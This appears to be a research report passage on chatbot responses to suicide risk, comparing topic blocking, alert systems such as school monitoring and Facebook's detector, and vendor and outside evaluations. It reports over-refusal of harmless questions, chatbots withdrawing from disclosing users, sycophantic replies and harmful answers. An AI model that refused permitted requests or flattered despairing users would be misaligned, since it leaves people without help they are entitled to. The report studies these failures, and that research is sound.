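The size of the improvement is less certain. The same team developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so the protocol may have given the models the judge's criteria. The test covered only single social media posts, with no follow-up and no attempt to obtain dangerous details, so it doesn't show that the protocol would keep working over months of conversation.

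The figures also weaken the claim that blocking is easy to audit. Both models had refused half of the selected Reddit posts in the main experiment, but only about a third when the researchers generated new replies from the same models. Changed settings may explain part of the drop. Even so, a tester who sees a model refuse because of its training can't be sure it will refuse again, although a separate filter would be more consistent.

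### Withdrawing without refusing

A chatbot can also discourage a person without refusing anything. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury. The participants worded each disclosure themselves, then recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource, and invited the person to say more.

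Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the user to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. After a disclosure of past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation at the seventh turn was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance at the first. The model still nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, and it became more likely to name the risk as disclosures accumulated. But it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies.

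Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal and argue that it could feel like rejection to someone who has turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma. That is plausible, but the participants were clinicians who were role-playing, so the study can't show how a person at risk would react. Every message also added a new risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of disclosing more from the effect of a longer conversation. Including seven-message chats about something harmless would have helped separate the two. The study tested one model from early 2025, and newer chatbots may behave differently.

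### When the user says no to a helpline

Most topic blocks come with a crisis referral, which is supposed to make up for the refusal but can do so only if the user accepts it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that willingness to seek help tends to be lowest among those with the worst symptoms. A refusal with a helpline number may therefore work worst for the people who most need help.

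In September 2026 Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed passive ideation, active ideation or intent, turned down every referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. All 17 chatbots did well at the start, giving a referral in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations.

Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user's first "no", while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. But once the subject changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies, compared with 91% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help.

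Of 8,818 chatbot replies urging the user to seek help, only 2.0% asked about obstacles such as cost, fear or a bad past experience. Suicide prevention training for laypeople treats working through those obstacles as central. A topic filter prevents a chatbot from doing this, because asking about the obstacles requires discussing the blocked topic.

The study also provides evidence in favor of blocking the topic. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 17. Laura Reiley feared that this had happened in her daughter's case, with a chatbot taking the place of a person. A block would prevent it. Newer versions also persisted less with referrals than their predecessors in all five pairs compared, so a developer who relies on good replies instead of a block has to retest them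 with every release.

Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They measured what chatbots do after a simulated user says "no", so the study doesn't show whether those responses would help or harm a real person. The simulated user declined in the same words every time and never explained or softened. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

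### Harmless questions

Over-caution is easiest to measure with questions that pose almost no danger. In a 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues, clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked three chatbots each question 100 times. HealthDay (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every very-low-risk question and that none of the three chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the levels in between.

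Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with Ash and newer general-purpose models. When a user asks how many suicides there are in the US each year, for example, a reply counts as direct if it gives the number and indirect if it instead asks what prompted the question. The table shows the share of direct answers.

| Model | Very low risk | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
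| Ash | 5% | 27% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 100% | 89–93% | 62–69% | 34–79% | 0–14% |
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 69% | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 65% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36% | 55% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Ash gave direct answers to very-low-risk questions about 5% of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did. Ash also answered low-risk questions more often than very-low-risk ones, so its caution didn't follow the clinicians' ratings at the bottom of the scale. The averages imply that only four of the 30 questions were rated very low risk, so one oddly worded question could shift the result a lot.

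Stamatis and colleagues warn that directness alone doesn't measure safety. Ash's reluctance could reflect sensitivity to risk, a conservative policy or indiscriminate avoidance. People also use mental health apps and homework helpers for different reasons. A therapist whose client suddenly asked for suicide statistics would probably want to know why before giving a number. When a general chatbot asks a nursing student why they want the statistics, it creates a small nuisance, repeated for every student who requests them.

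The GPT-5 models show the opposite fault. They answered every very-low-risk question, but they also directly answered between a third and four-fifths of the high-risk ones, a failure that makes blocking attractive. Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest that a developer can avoid both extremes. Like Ash, it directly answered none of the high-risk or very-high-risk questions, but it answered ten times as many of the very-low-risk ones. Some of Ash's extra caution did make it safer on the ten campaign-group prompts, where 0.4% of its replies were potentially harmful, compared with 8% of Gemini's. After a follow-up message meant to weaken the safeguards, however, both rates were about 10%.

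### Talking about suicide, and avoiding the word

Judd and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues as evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't induce suicidal ideation and may reduce it. NHS England tells its staff the same. This weakens the case for blocking the topic because it counts against the idea that raising the subject is harmful even when someone handles it well.

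The clinical research removes one reason to ban the question, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can ask it as safely or handle the conversation that follows. In a clinic, a trained person asks, listens to the answer and can arrange care. A chatbot may ask well and then handle the answer badly, as Ursula Whiteside's criticisms of Sophie Rottenberg's log suggest.

Blocking can also change how people write. Users who learn that certain words end the conversation may avoid them, which leaves the filter less to detect. People already discuss suicide in veiled terms, as in the Chinese group chats that Wang and colleagues collected. That study doesn't show whether they did so to avoid filters or for other possible reasons, such as habit or privacy.

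A filter can prevent a chatbot from learning to recognize a user's private code for self-harm. The Ash user who had such a code later sent messages written only in it. The app's separate safety classifier did not react, but the conversational model recognized the code and gave the user crisis resources. It could do so only because the user had been able to discuss self-harm with it. This is a single case, but the mechanism is general, because people can't explain their private language to a chatbot that ends the conversation when they try.

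### Measured costs and inferred ones

Researchers have measured what chatbots write far more often than how it affects people. This limits the evidence for the claimed benefits of blocking as much as the evidence for its costs.

| Effect of blocking or refusing | What researchers measured | What people infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful replies | Ratings of replies to test prompts | Fewer deaths |
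| Harmless questions go unanswered | Direct answers to 30 questions | Students and relatives lose useful help |
| Disclosures get no real reply | Refusals and faults in replies to posts | People feel dismissed and stop seeking help |
| A referral replaces a conversation | Chatbots' replies to a scripted "no" | People who decline are left with nobody |
| Users avoid the blocked words | Veiled language in group chats | The filter causes it and misses more people |

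Blocking scores best almost by definition on a measure that counts only harmful replies. Goel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting inattention to a disclosure as a fault. On that kind of measure, a refusal lowers the score even before anyone knows what the user did next.

The third premise of the case for blocking, that a refusal does little harm, is therefore weakest for people who disclose distress. For a user who asks only for dangerous details, the premise looks sound, and a refusal that still acknowledges the person does even less harm. The evidence isn't enough to quantify the harm to someone whom a chatbot turns away. A developer can prefer a good reply to a refusal without that figure, but needs some confidence that the chatbot will reliably reply well.

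## Systems that alert other people, and their false alarms

An alert brings in a parent, a school, a friend or the police, and nobody can take it back, whereas a bad reply or a needless refusal stays between the user and the chatbot. Chatbot developers can learn from US schools, which have used software that sends such alerts for about a decade, and from Facebook, which built its own system in 2017.

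### School monitoring software

Monitoring software scans what students write and search for, links anything worrying to a named student, and alerts staff, whereas the web filters that federal law requires on school devices block certain pages. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times finding that schools use monitoring software to look for self-harm or suicide risk in almost half of American schoolchildren.

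*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of the 14 companies it found selling this software. Ten companies reported using AI to flag activity, but only six had people who reviewed the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock. Two offered crisis responses by their own staff, who could call the police at their discretion.

Gaggle, one of the largest student-monitoring companies, covers about 6 million students. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, explain that its software sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to reviewers, who alert the school if the problem might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, the reviewers phone school officials, and in rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

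The companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so the best figures come from school districts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, and figures that officers in Polk County, Florida, gave at public meetings. *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* (The Pitch) describes a small district that uses Bark, a free product. The other districts in the table used Gaggle.

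| District | Alerts of all kinds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Over 1,200 in 10 months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrollment | Many were serious and many were false, but nobody published a count |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |
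| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year, 281 of them for suicide | The district doesn't measure how well the software works |
| New Franklin, Missouri | Hundreds of thousands since 2022, for about 400 students | Staff say it helped them find some students who may have considered self-harm |

The Lawrence figures imply a PPV of a little over a third, but they cover nudity, bullying and violence as well as self-harm. An alert that officials took seriously doesn't always mean a student was in danger. Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already removed some false alarms, so the software alone is probably wrong more often.

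The alert counts are hard to compare. Gaggle alerted staff to about one student in ten in Vancouver over a year, while Polk County's safety program received about one alert a year for every 800 students. The Polk program may have received only the most serious alerts, which would help explain why about one in seven led to an involuntary hospitalization. The figures don't show how many of those students needed to be hospitalized.

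Some false alarms came from schoolwork. Lurye describes a Lawrence student whom the software flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, describes a 13-year-old who wrote in an assignment about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. Gaggle reported the student, and school officials reacted as if the crisis were still happening.

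The worst outcome in Lurye's article began with a different kind of alert, when Gaggle's software flagged a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee for an offensive joke about killing people. Police arrested her that morning, and by her mother's account they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment, but Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. A better detector might have recognized the joke, but a less drastic rule for responding to alerts would also have prevented the arrest.

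### Facebook's suicide-detection program

Facebook had long let users report worrying posts by other people. In 2017 it began using machine learning to find such posts itself. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) gives the company's account of the method. Classifiers score the post and the comments on it by how closely they resemble confirmed cases of suicidal expression. A second model combines these scores with details such as the hour and the day of the week. The comments matter because friends tend to ask where a person is when the danger is immediate and offer to talk when it is less urgent.

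A trained employee reviews each flagged post and can show the user helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may call the local authorities. Card reports more than 1,000 wellness checks, in which first responders visit a person, from the program's first year or so. Two months later, the publicly reported total was 3,500. According to the Advisory Board (2019), Mark Zuckerberg described those visited as people "who needed help", and Facebook ran the program everywhere except the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

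Facebook did not publish how many of the 3,500 were in danger. Mason Marks, a physician and legal scholar, complained in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that the company had refused to share the system's accuracy. New Atlas reports that Facebook, citing privacy, said it didn't track the outcomes of its calls to emergency services. Without those outcomes, Facebook couldn't calculate a PPV for the calls, its most intrusive action.

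Other critics wanted Facebook's program to meet the standards of medical research. A commentary in Fortune (2017) called for a controlled trial and for long-term studies of whether the program discouraged suicidal people from posting. A paper in the Annals of Internal Medicine, which CBS News summarized, also called for outside review and informed consent. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* found no public research on the program's accuracy, scale or effectiveness, and no clear account of what Facebook did with the information after a crisis.

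In September 2021 Facebook noted on Card's post that the description might be outdated and referred readers to its Safety Center. The most visible change since then is that Meta's newer alerts go to supervising parents, rather than to first responders as in Facebook's 2017 program.

### Parental alerts and Trusted Contact in ChatGPT

OpenAI's two alert features are parental alerts, which started in September 2025, and Trusted Contact, which is for adults and started in May 2026. The table draws on two OpenAI help pages, *Parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

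| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Teenagers who link their account to a parent's | Adults who name one person, who must accept within a week |
| What triggers an alert | Prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Who reviews it | A small team of trained reviewers | Trained reviewers |
| What the recipient learns | That activity may indicate a serious self-harm concern, with links to help | That the user may have discussed suicide in a worrying way |
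| Does the user get a warning? | The page mentions none | Yes, before any reviewer reads the conversation |
| Can the user leave? | Yes, but the parent finds out | Yes, at any time |

Neither feature shares the conversation with the recipient. OpenAI asks the trusted contact to check in, listen, and help the user find support. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide if they're worried, and tells them that they aren't solely responsible for the person's safety.

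The trigger for Trusted Contact has apparently become narrower. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) said the feature would respond to talk of self-harm, while the current help page refers only to suicide. It is unclear whether non-suicidal self-injury still counts. OpenAI also promised in the launch post that a person would review every alert before it went out, and aimed to complete each review in under an hour.

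None of these pages includes an error rate. OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect what the user is feeling, but argued in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that an occasional false alarm was better than staying silent. Whether that is right depends on how often false alarms occur. OpenAI could, without revealing anything about a user, publish the share of software flags that reviewers reject. To learn how many of the alerts it sends are false, it would have to follow up with families.

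OpenAI's position on calling the police about self-harm is less clear. The company made no such referrals in August 2025, but the next month it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes notifying the police about imminent and credible threats to *other people*. For self-harm, it describes encouraging users to seek help and sometimes alerting parents.

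### What false alerts cost

Distress is the best-measured harm, at least among parents. For *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (2025), Burke, Bettis and colleagues surveyed 217 US parents who had recently received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. On average, the parents rated their nervousness at 2.05 and their sadness at 1.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. All of them were at least a little concerned about their child after reading the alert, so the ratings don't show how parents feel after a clear false alarm.

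Of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey, the researchers left out 73 (25%) because those parents felt no concern after reading the alert. That 25% isn't a false-alarm rate. It is too low because an earlier screening question had already excluded parents who weren't concerned, but it may also include valid alerts that parents were wrong to dismiss.

The survey asked only parents, so it did not measure the children's distress. A lawyer Lurye interviewed said many children remember involuntary psychiatric examinations as traumatic, but he gave no figure.

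Individual cases of unwanted police contact are well documented, but there is almost no data on how often it happens. Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* reports that some districts have after-hours alerts sent to the police. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* describes a police visit to a Missouri family in the middle of the night after an alert. Researchers who studied school monitoring wrote in Time that nobody documents how schools and police respond to alerts, or whether the student gets care or has a violent encounter with an officer.

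Monitoring and alerts can reveal private information. Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the links could open without a password. Bryan and Lurye found at least six students whose writing about their sexuality or gender may have outed them to school officials. In a 2024 Center for Democracy and Technology survey, cited in The Pitch, 18% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Trusted Contact reveals much less, but a friend or relative who receives its short message still learns that suicide came up.

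Reviewers who get too many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that Gaggle sent nearly 190 alerts in its first weeks, many outside school hours, and that the superintendent described staff as overwhelmed. In New Franklin, even 200,000 alerts would be 500 per student, more than any school can investigate. Neither article reports how many true alerts staff missed as a result.

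The MMGuardian survey gives a little evidence against alert fatigue. Parents had received an average of 15 suicide alerts since subscribing, yet about 70% opened the latest one within five minutes. But parents who had stopped reading the alerts were unlikely to join the study.

For a chatbot, the most important risk of alerting other people is that users stop disclosing. A Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". An Oklahoma student stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. About a quarter of the parents Burke and colleagues surveyed thought the alert had damaged their child's trust in them. Nobody in these accounts measured how many people at risk stopped disclosing.

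People who know that flagged messages reach someone can also use them to ask for help. A middle school student near Seattle who may have been a trafficking victim did this, knowing that a staff member read the flagged messages. A chatbot user who chooses a trusted contact might do the same. OpenAI's advance warning gives the user a chance to speak to that contact first, though it also reminds them that what they write can lead to someone outside the conversation being alerted.

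Alert systems may make more errors for some groups of students than for others, but this has been poorly measured. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 55% of LGBTQ+ students said that flagged activity had gotten them or someone they knew into trouble, compared with 41% of other students. LGBTQ+ students are more likely to have suicidal thoughts and may therefore send more messages that deserve an alert, so this gap can't be read as a difference in error rates. According to an American Civil Liberties Union report cited in The Pitch, algorithms are worse at interpreting Black dialects, and tools for detecting hate speech and bullying flag Black students' posts disproportionately, though detecting suicide risk is a different task.

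Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used data from Bark, which monitors both English and Spanish. They report accuracy above 95% for severe self-harm alerts but don't break this down by language, and they had no information on race. Readers can't work out the false-alarm rate for any group from that figure.

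Filters can also block content unequally. In the same survey, 42% of Black students said filters were more likely to block content associated with students of color, compared with 28% of white students.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders argue that reaching a student in danger is worth a needless conversation. A counselor in Vancouver said that even a false alarm lets her meet a student she doesn't know. Officials in Lawrence said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but the Lawrence Journal-World reported that the district, which students were suing, later switched to a similar product.

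The strongest published evidence that alerts reach people is in the MMGuardian survey, where 32% of parents said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. Three-quarters asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and 62% said the alert had improved their relationship overall. These parents pay for monitoring and chose to answer a survey about it, so other parents may react less well.

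The companies' counts of lives saved are much weaker evidence. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in a single year. Education Week (2021) explains that Gaggle based this number on reports from school districts, flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. At an annual suicide rate of 0.01%, about 600 of Gaggle's 6 million students would die by suicide in a year. Gaggle's count is more than twice that, so it must include many students who would have survived anyway.

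The results in Neosho, Missouri, are harder to dismiss. The district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, another monitoring product, and had none in the four years before The Pitch's article. If deaths occurred independently at a steady rate of two a year, the chance of four years without one would be about 0.03%. But suicides can cluster, and the district may have adopted Beacon after an unusually bad period. It also taught students coping skills and told them where to get help. Tracy Clements, the district's former counseling director, gives the software only part of the credit. She describes driving to a student's home after one alert, finding signs of real danger, and arranging help.

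GoGuardian also says that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, but those counties may differ in other ways, such as income or access to care. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring reduces suicides. They quote a 2023 RAND study that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. However, K-12 Dive reports that the RAND researchers heard of real cases in interviews with school staff and health care providers.

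One of Facebook's best-known successes is weak evidence that its detector works. TheBlaze, citing the New York Times, reports that Facebook helped police in South Carolina find a man in crisis by giving them his phone's location. Two people had already called the police, so Facebook's main contribution was locating him.

### Words, context and blocking

Most of this evidence comes from software that judges one document, search or post at a time, so it can't show how often alerts based on a whole conversation would be wrong. The homework cases suggest that many mistakes come from reacting to a subject instead of a person's state, a fault topic filters share.

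Card says that Facebook's first model was useless to reviewers because words like "die" and "goodbye" appeared in so many harmless posts. The team improved it by training on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged safe, such as those that used suicidal language to complain about homework. This training helped the model distinguish such posts from those by people who were suicidal. Card gives no false-alarm rate before or after the change.

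Sumner and colleagues compared 227 students who had triggered a severe self-harm alert with 1,135 classmates who were similarly active online. They counted how many of eight kinds of worrying content, such as bullying, violence or signs of depression, Bark had detected earlier for each student. The odds of a severe alert rose with this number. They were about four times as high for students with one kind as for students with none, and about 79 times as high for students with at least five, though the true value of that last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 180.

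This supports using a student's history, but the study's outcome was another alert from the same company's software. Reviewers had confirmed each severe alert, but the study didn't track which students attempted suicide. It also didn't test whether alerts based on accumulated signals raise fewer false alarms than alerts based on a single message.

A chatbot can get more context by asking the user. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that asks the student whether it has understood correctly when it detects a possible risk. If the student confirms a severe concern, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This should spare some students a false alarm, but a student in danger who denies it could wait a day for help.

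Blocking avoids alerts altogether. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) considers a school that blocks harmful websites instead of scanning students' typing. Fewer students would have unwanted contact with the police, but the school would lose some of its ability to monitor students, including those it might have helped. A chatbot developer has more options, such as alerting a person the user chose in advance, after warning the user and without sharing a transcript. Such an alert does less harm when it is wrong than a police visit does, so it can be worth sending at a lower probability of danger.

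## Published results from deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies publish more about how their chatbots reply to people at risk than about how often their alerts are wrong. The companies choose their own tests, and most of their scores come from conversations they wrote or picked for difficulty. Outside groups have tested some of the same products, and one company has audited a large sample of real conversations.

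### OpenAI's estimates and scores

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Common Sense Media's risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the 0.15% rate still holds, that would be over 1.5 million people a week, but OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users' behavior changed.

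The estimates came with results for a GPT-5 update that OpenAI released on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide rated 91% of the new version's replies as meeting OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard dropped by 65% in real use.

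The automated scores imply that failures fell from 23% to 9%. That 61% drop is close to the estimate for real use, which is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. Experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a different panel might have set a different standard.

OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be well below 9%. Even if ChatGPT replied badly to only one in 100 of the 1.5 million, that would be 15,000 people a week.

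OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations in which users asked for self-harm or suicide instructions. When Adam Raine's parents sued the company, it had admitted that its safeguards could fail in long conversations.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described its safety summaries, the notes that carry warnings from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a note when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from ChatGPT's general memory of a user's preferences. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT can use the note to help calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

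Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider the note. The time limit matters because suicidal intent can pass within hours.

In OpenAI's tests, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. For harm to others, the gains were 16% and 52%.

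OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If the share of safe replies rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, so the earlier version failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests. If OpenAI instead means that failures fell by half, safe replies could have risen from 90% to 95% or from 20% to 60%. The first reading fits OpenAI's wording better.

On that reading, ChatGPT did much worse on these tests than on the long conversations of October 2025, where it scored over 95%. In the October set the user asked for instructions, while in the May set a later request could look harmless to a model that didn't connect it with earlier signs. Peart and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.5 when worrying cues were scattered through a conversation.

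OpenAI didn't publish a false-positive rate for the summaries. It did compare replies in everyday chats with and without them, and users had no meaningful preference. That suggests the summaries don't make ChatGPT worse for most people. The comparison gives little evidence about crime novelists or nursing students, who are more likely than most users to get a mistaken summary.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could reflect trivial errors in most notes or serious errors in a minority. On a scale from 1 to 5, as many as one note in six could have received the lowest score. Errors in a note are more serious than errors in a single reply because they can affect later conversations, and the user may not know why ChatGPT has become cautious.

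### Claude's banner and test scores

Anthropic uses a separate classifier to decide when to show users of its chatbot, Claude, a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic describes the classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations and flags possible suicidal ideation, as well as fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm. For fiction, it therefore works much like a topic filter, but a novelist who triggers it only sees the banner and can keep talking to Claude.

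Anthropic openly accepts false alarms, writing in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity." Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it has no consequences for their account. It now also offers a tool from the nonprofit Koko for making a safety plan, which takes about five minutes and needs no account.

Once the banner has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours, so the novelist does not see it on every page. But someone who gets worse soon after dismissing it has to rely on Claude's replies for a referral. Neither of Anthropic's descriptions includes the classifier's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

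Anthropic has published scores for Claude's replies. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations continued midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored almost as well as its successors on single messages but failed 44% of the multi-turn scenarios. Testing only single messages would have missed nearly all of the difference between these models.

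The multi-turn test also penalizes Claude for refusing too much or pushing resources too hard. Some of the 14% of scenarios that Opus 4.5 failed therefore involved excessive caution, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Anthropic's third test used conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, in which they described mental health struggles, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The tested model had to continue each conversation from the middle, with an older Claude model's replies presented as its own. This measures whether a model can recover from chatbot drift, which is hard because, as Weilnhammer and colleagues found, bad replies tend to lead to more bad replies.

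Recovering from flattery seems to be harder. In a similar test on conversations in which Claude might have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. The result is still a concern for despairing users, because a chatbot that agrees too readily may agree that things are hopeless.

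In the same post, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of messages with clear risk and refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. A model can evidently respond well to clear risk without refusing many harmless requests when the two kinds of message are easy to tell apart. The choice between a topic filter and risk inference matters most for messages with unclear intent, such as fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic also tested single messages of this kind, but the post has no separate score for them.

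### Newer Claude models

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that two later Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had regressed somewhat in discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before each conversation. The change protects people who use claude.ai, but outside developers who build products on the same models have to write their own instructions.

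In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1, tested for a September release, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That result covers harmful requests in general, not only self-harm. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Opus 4.5's scores are therefore an unreliable guide to the current models.

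Transluce, a research organization, published the most extensive outside evaluation in August 2026. The organization ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 kinds of behavior, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and were much more likely than older ones to help users connect with other people. They still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Transluce attributes many of the remaining problems to models treating a user's situation as a practical task. For example, some models would help with creative writing even when its details suggested that it was about the user's own death. Banning suicide in fiction would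 prevent this, but it would also stop models from helping novelists who write about suicide. A detector that used the rest of the conversation might distinguish novelists from users at risk, but Transluce's results show that current models often don't.

Three of the companies gave Transluce access to study their consumer apps as well as the versions they sell to developers. Apart from the resource banners, the apps were not generally safer than the developer versions. Anthropic, however, says that the system prompt on claude.ai improves how the model handles harmful requests. Both may be right, because Transluce's finding generalizes across companies and Anthropic's covers many kinds of harmful request.

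### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also examined how the mental health chatbot Ash handles real users. Ash has two independent safeguards. The conversational model can recognize risk and recommend a helpline in its reply, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages in two stages. The first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and the slower second stage checks the flag. If the second stage confirms a suicide risk, a banner appears and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

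The audit looked for conversations that the classifier had missed. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. They used a language model as a judge, running it four times on each conversation to detect suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

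| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicidal ideation or NSSI | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

In September, one flag in the judge's four readings was enough to trigger a review. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three. Much of the fall from 576 to 224 reflects this change.

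The classifier missed a substantial share of cases. Even if all 456 of the judge-flagged conversations it caught were true cases, its sensitivity among flagged conversations would be only 85%, and it could be much lower. Clinicians found suicidal ideation or NSSI in 1% of a separate random sample, which would mean about 200 cases in the 20,000 conversations. Since the classifier missed 80, it would have caught about 60%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on six conversations.

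The conversational model made up for nearly all of these misses. The classifier missed messages that one user wrote in a private code for self-harm, and this case shows how earlier context can help the conversational model make up for a miss. The 77 successes as a group are weaker evidence that context helps, because the conversational model and the classifier also differ in size and training.

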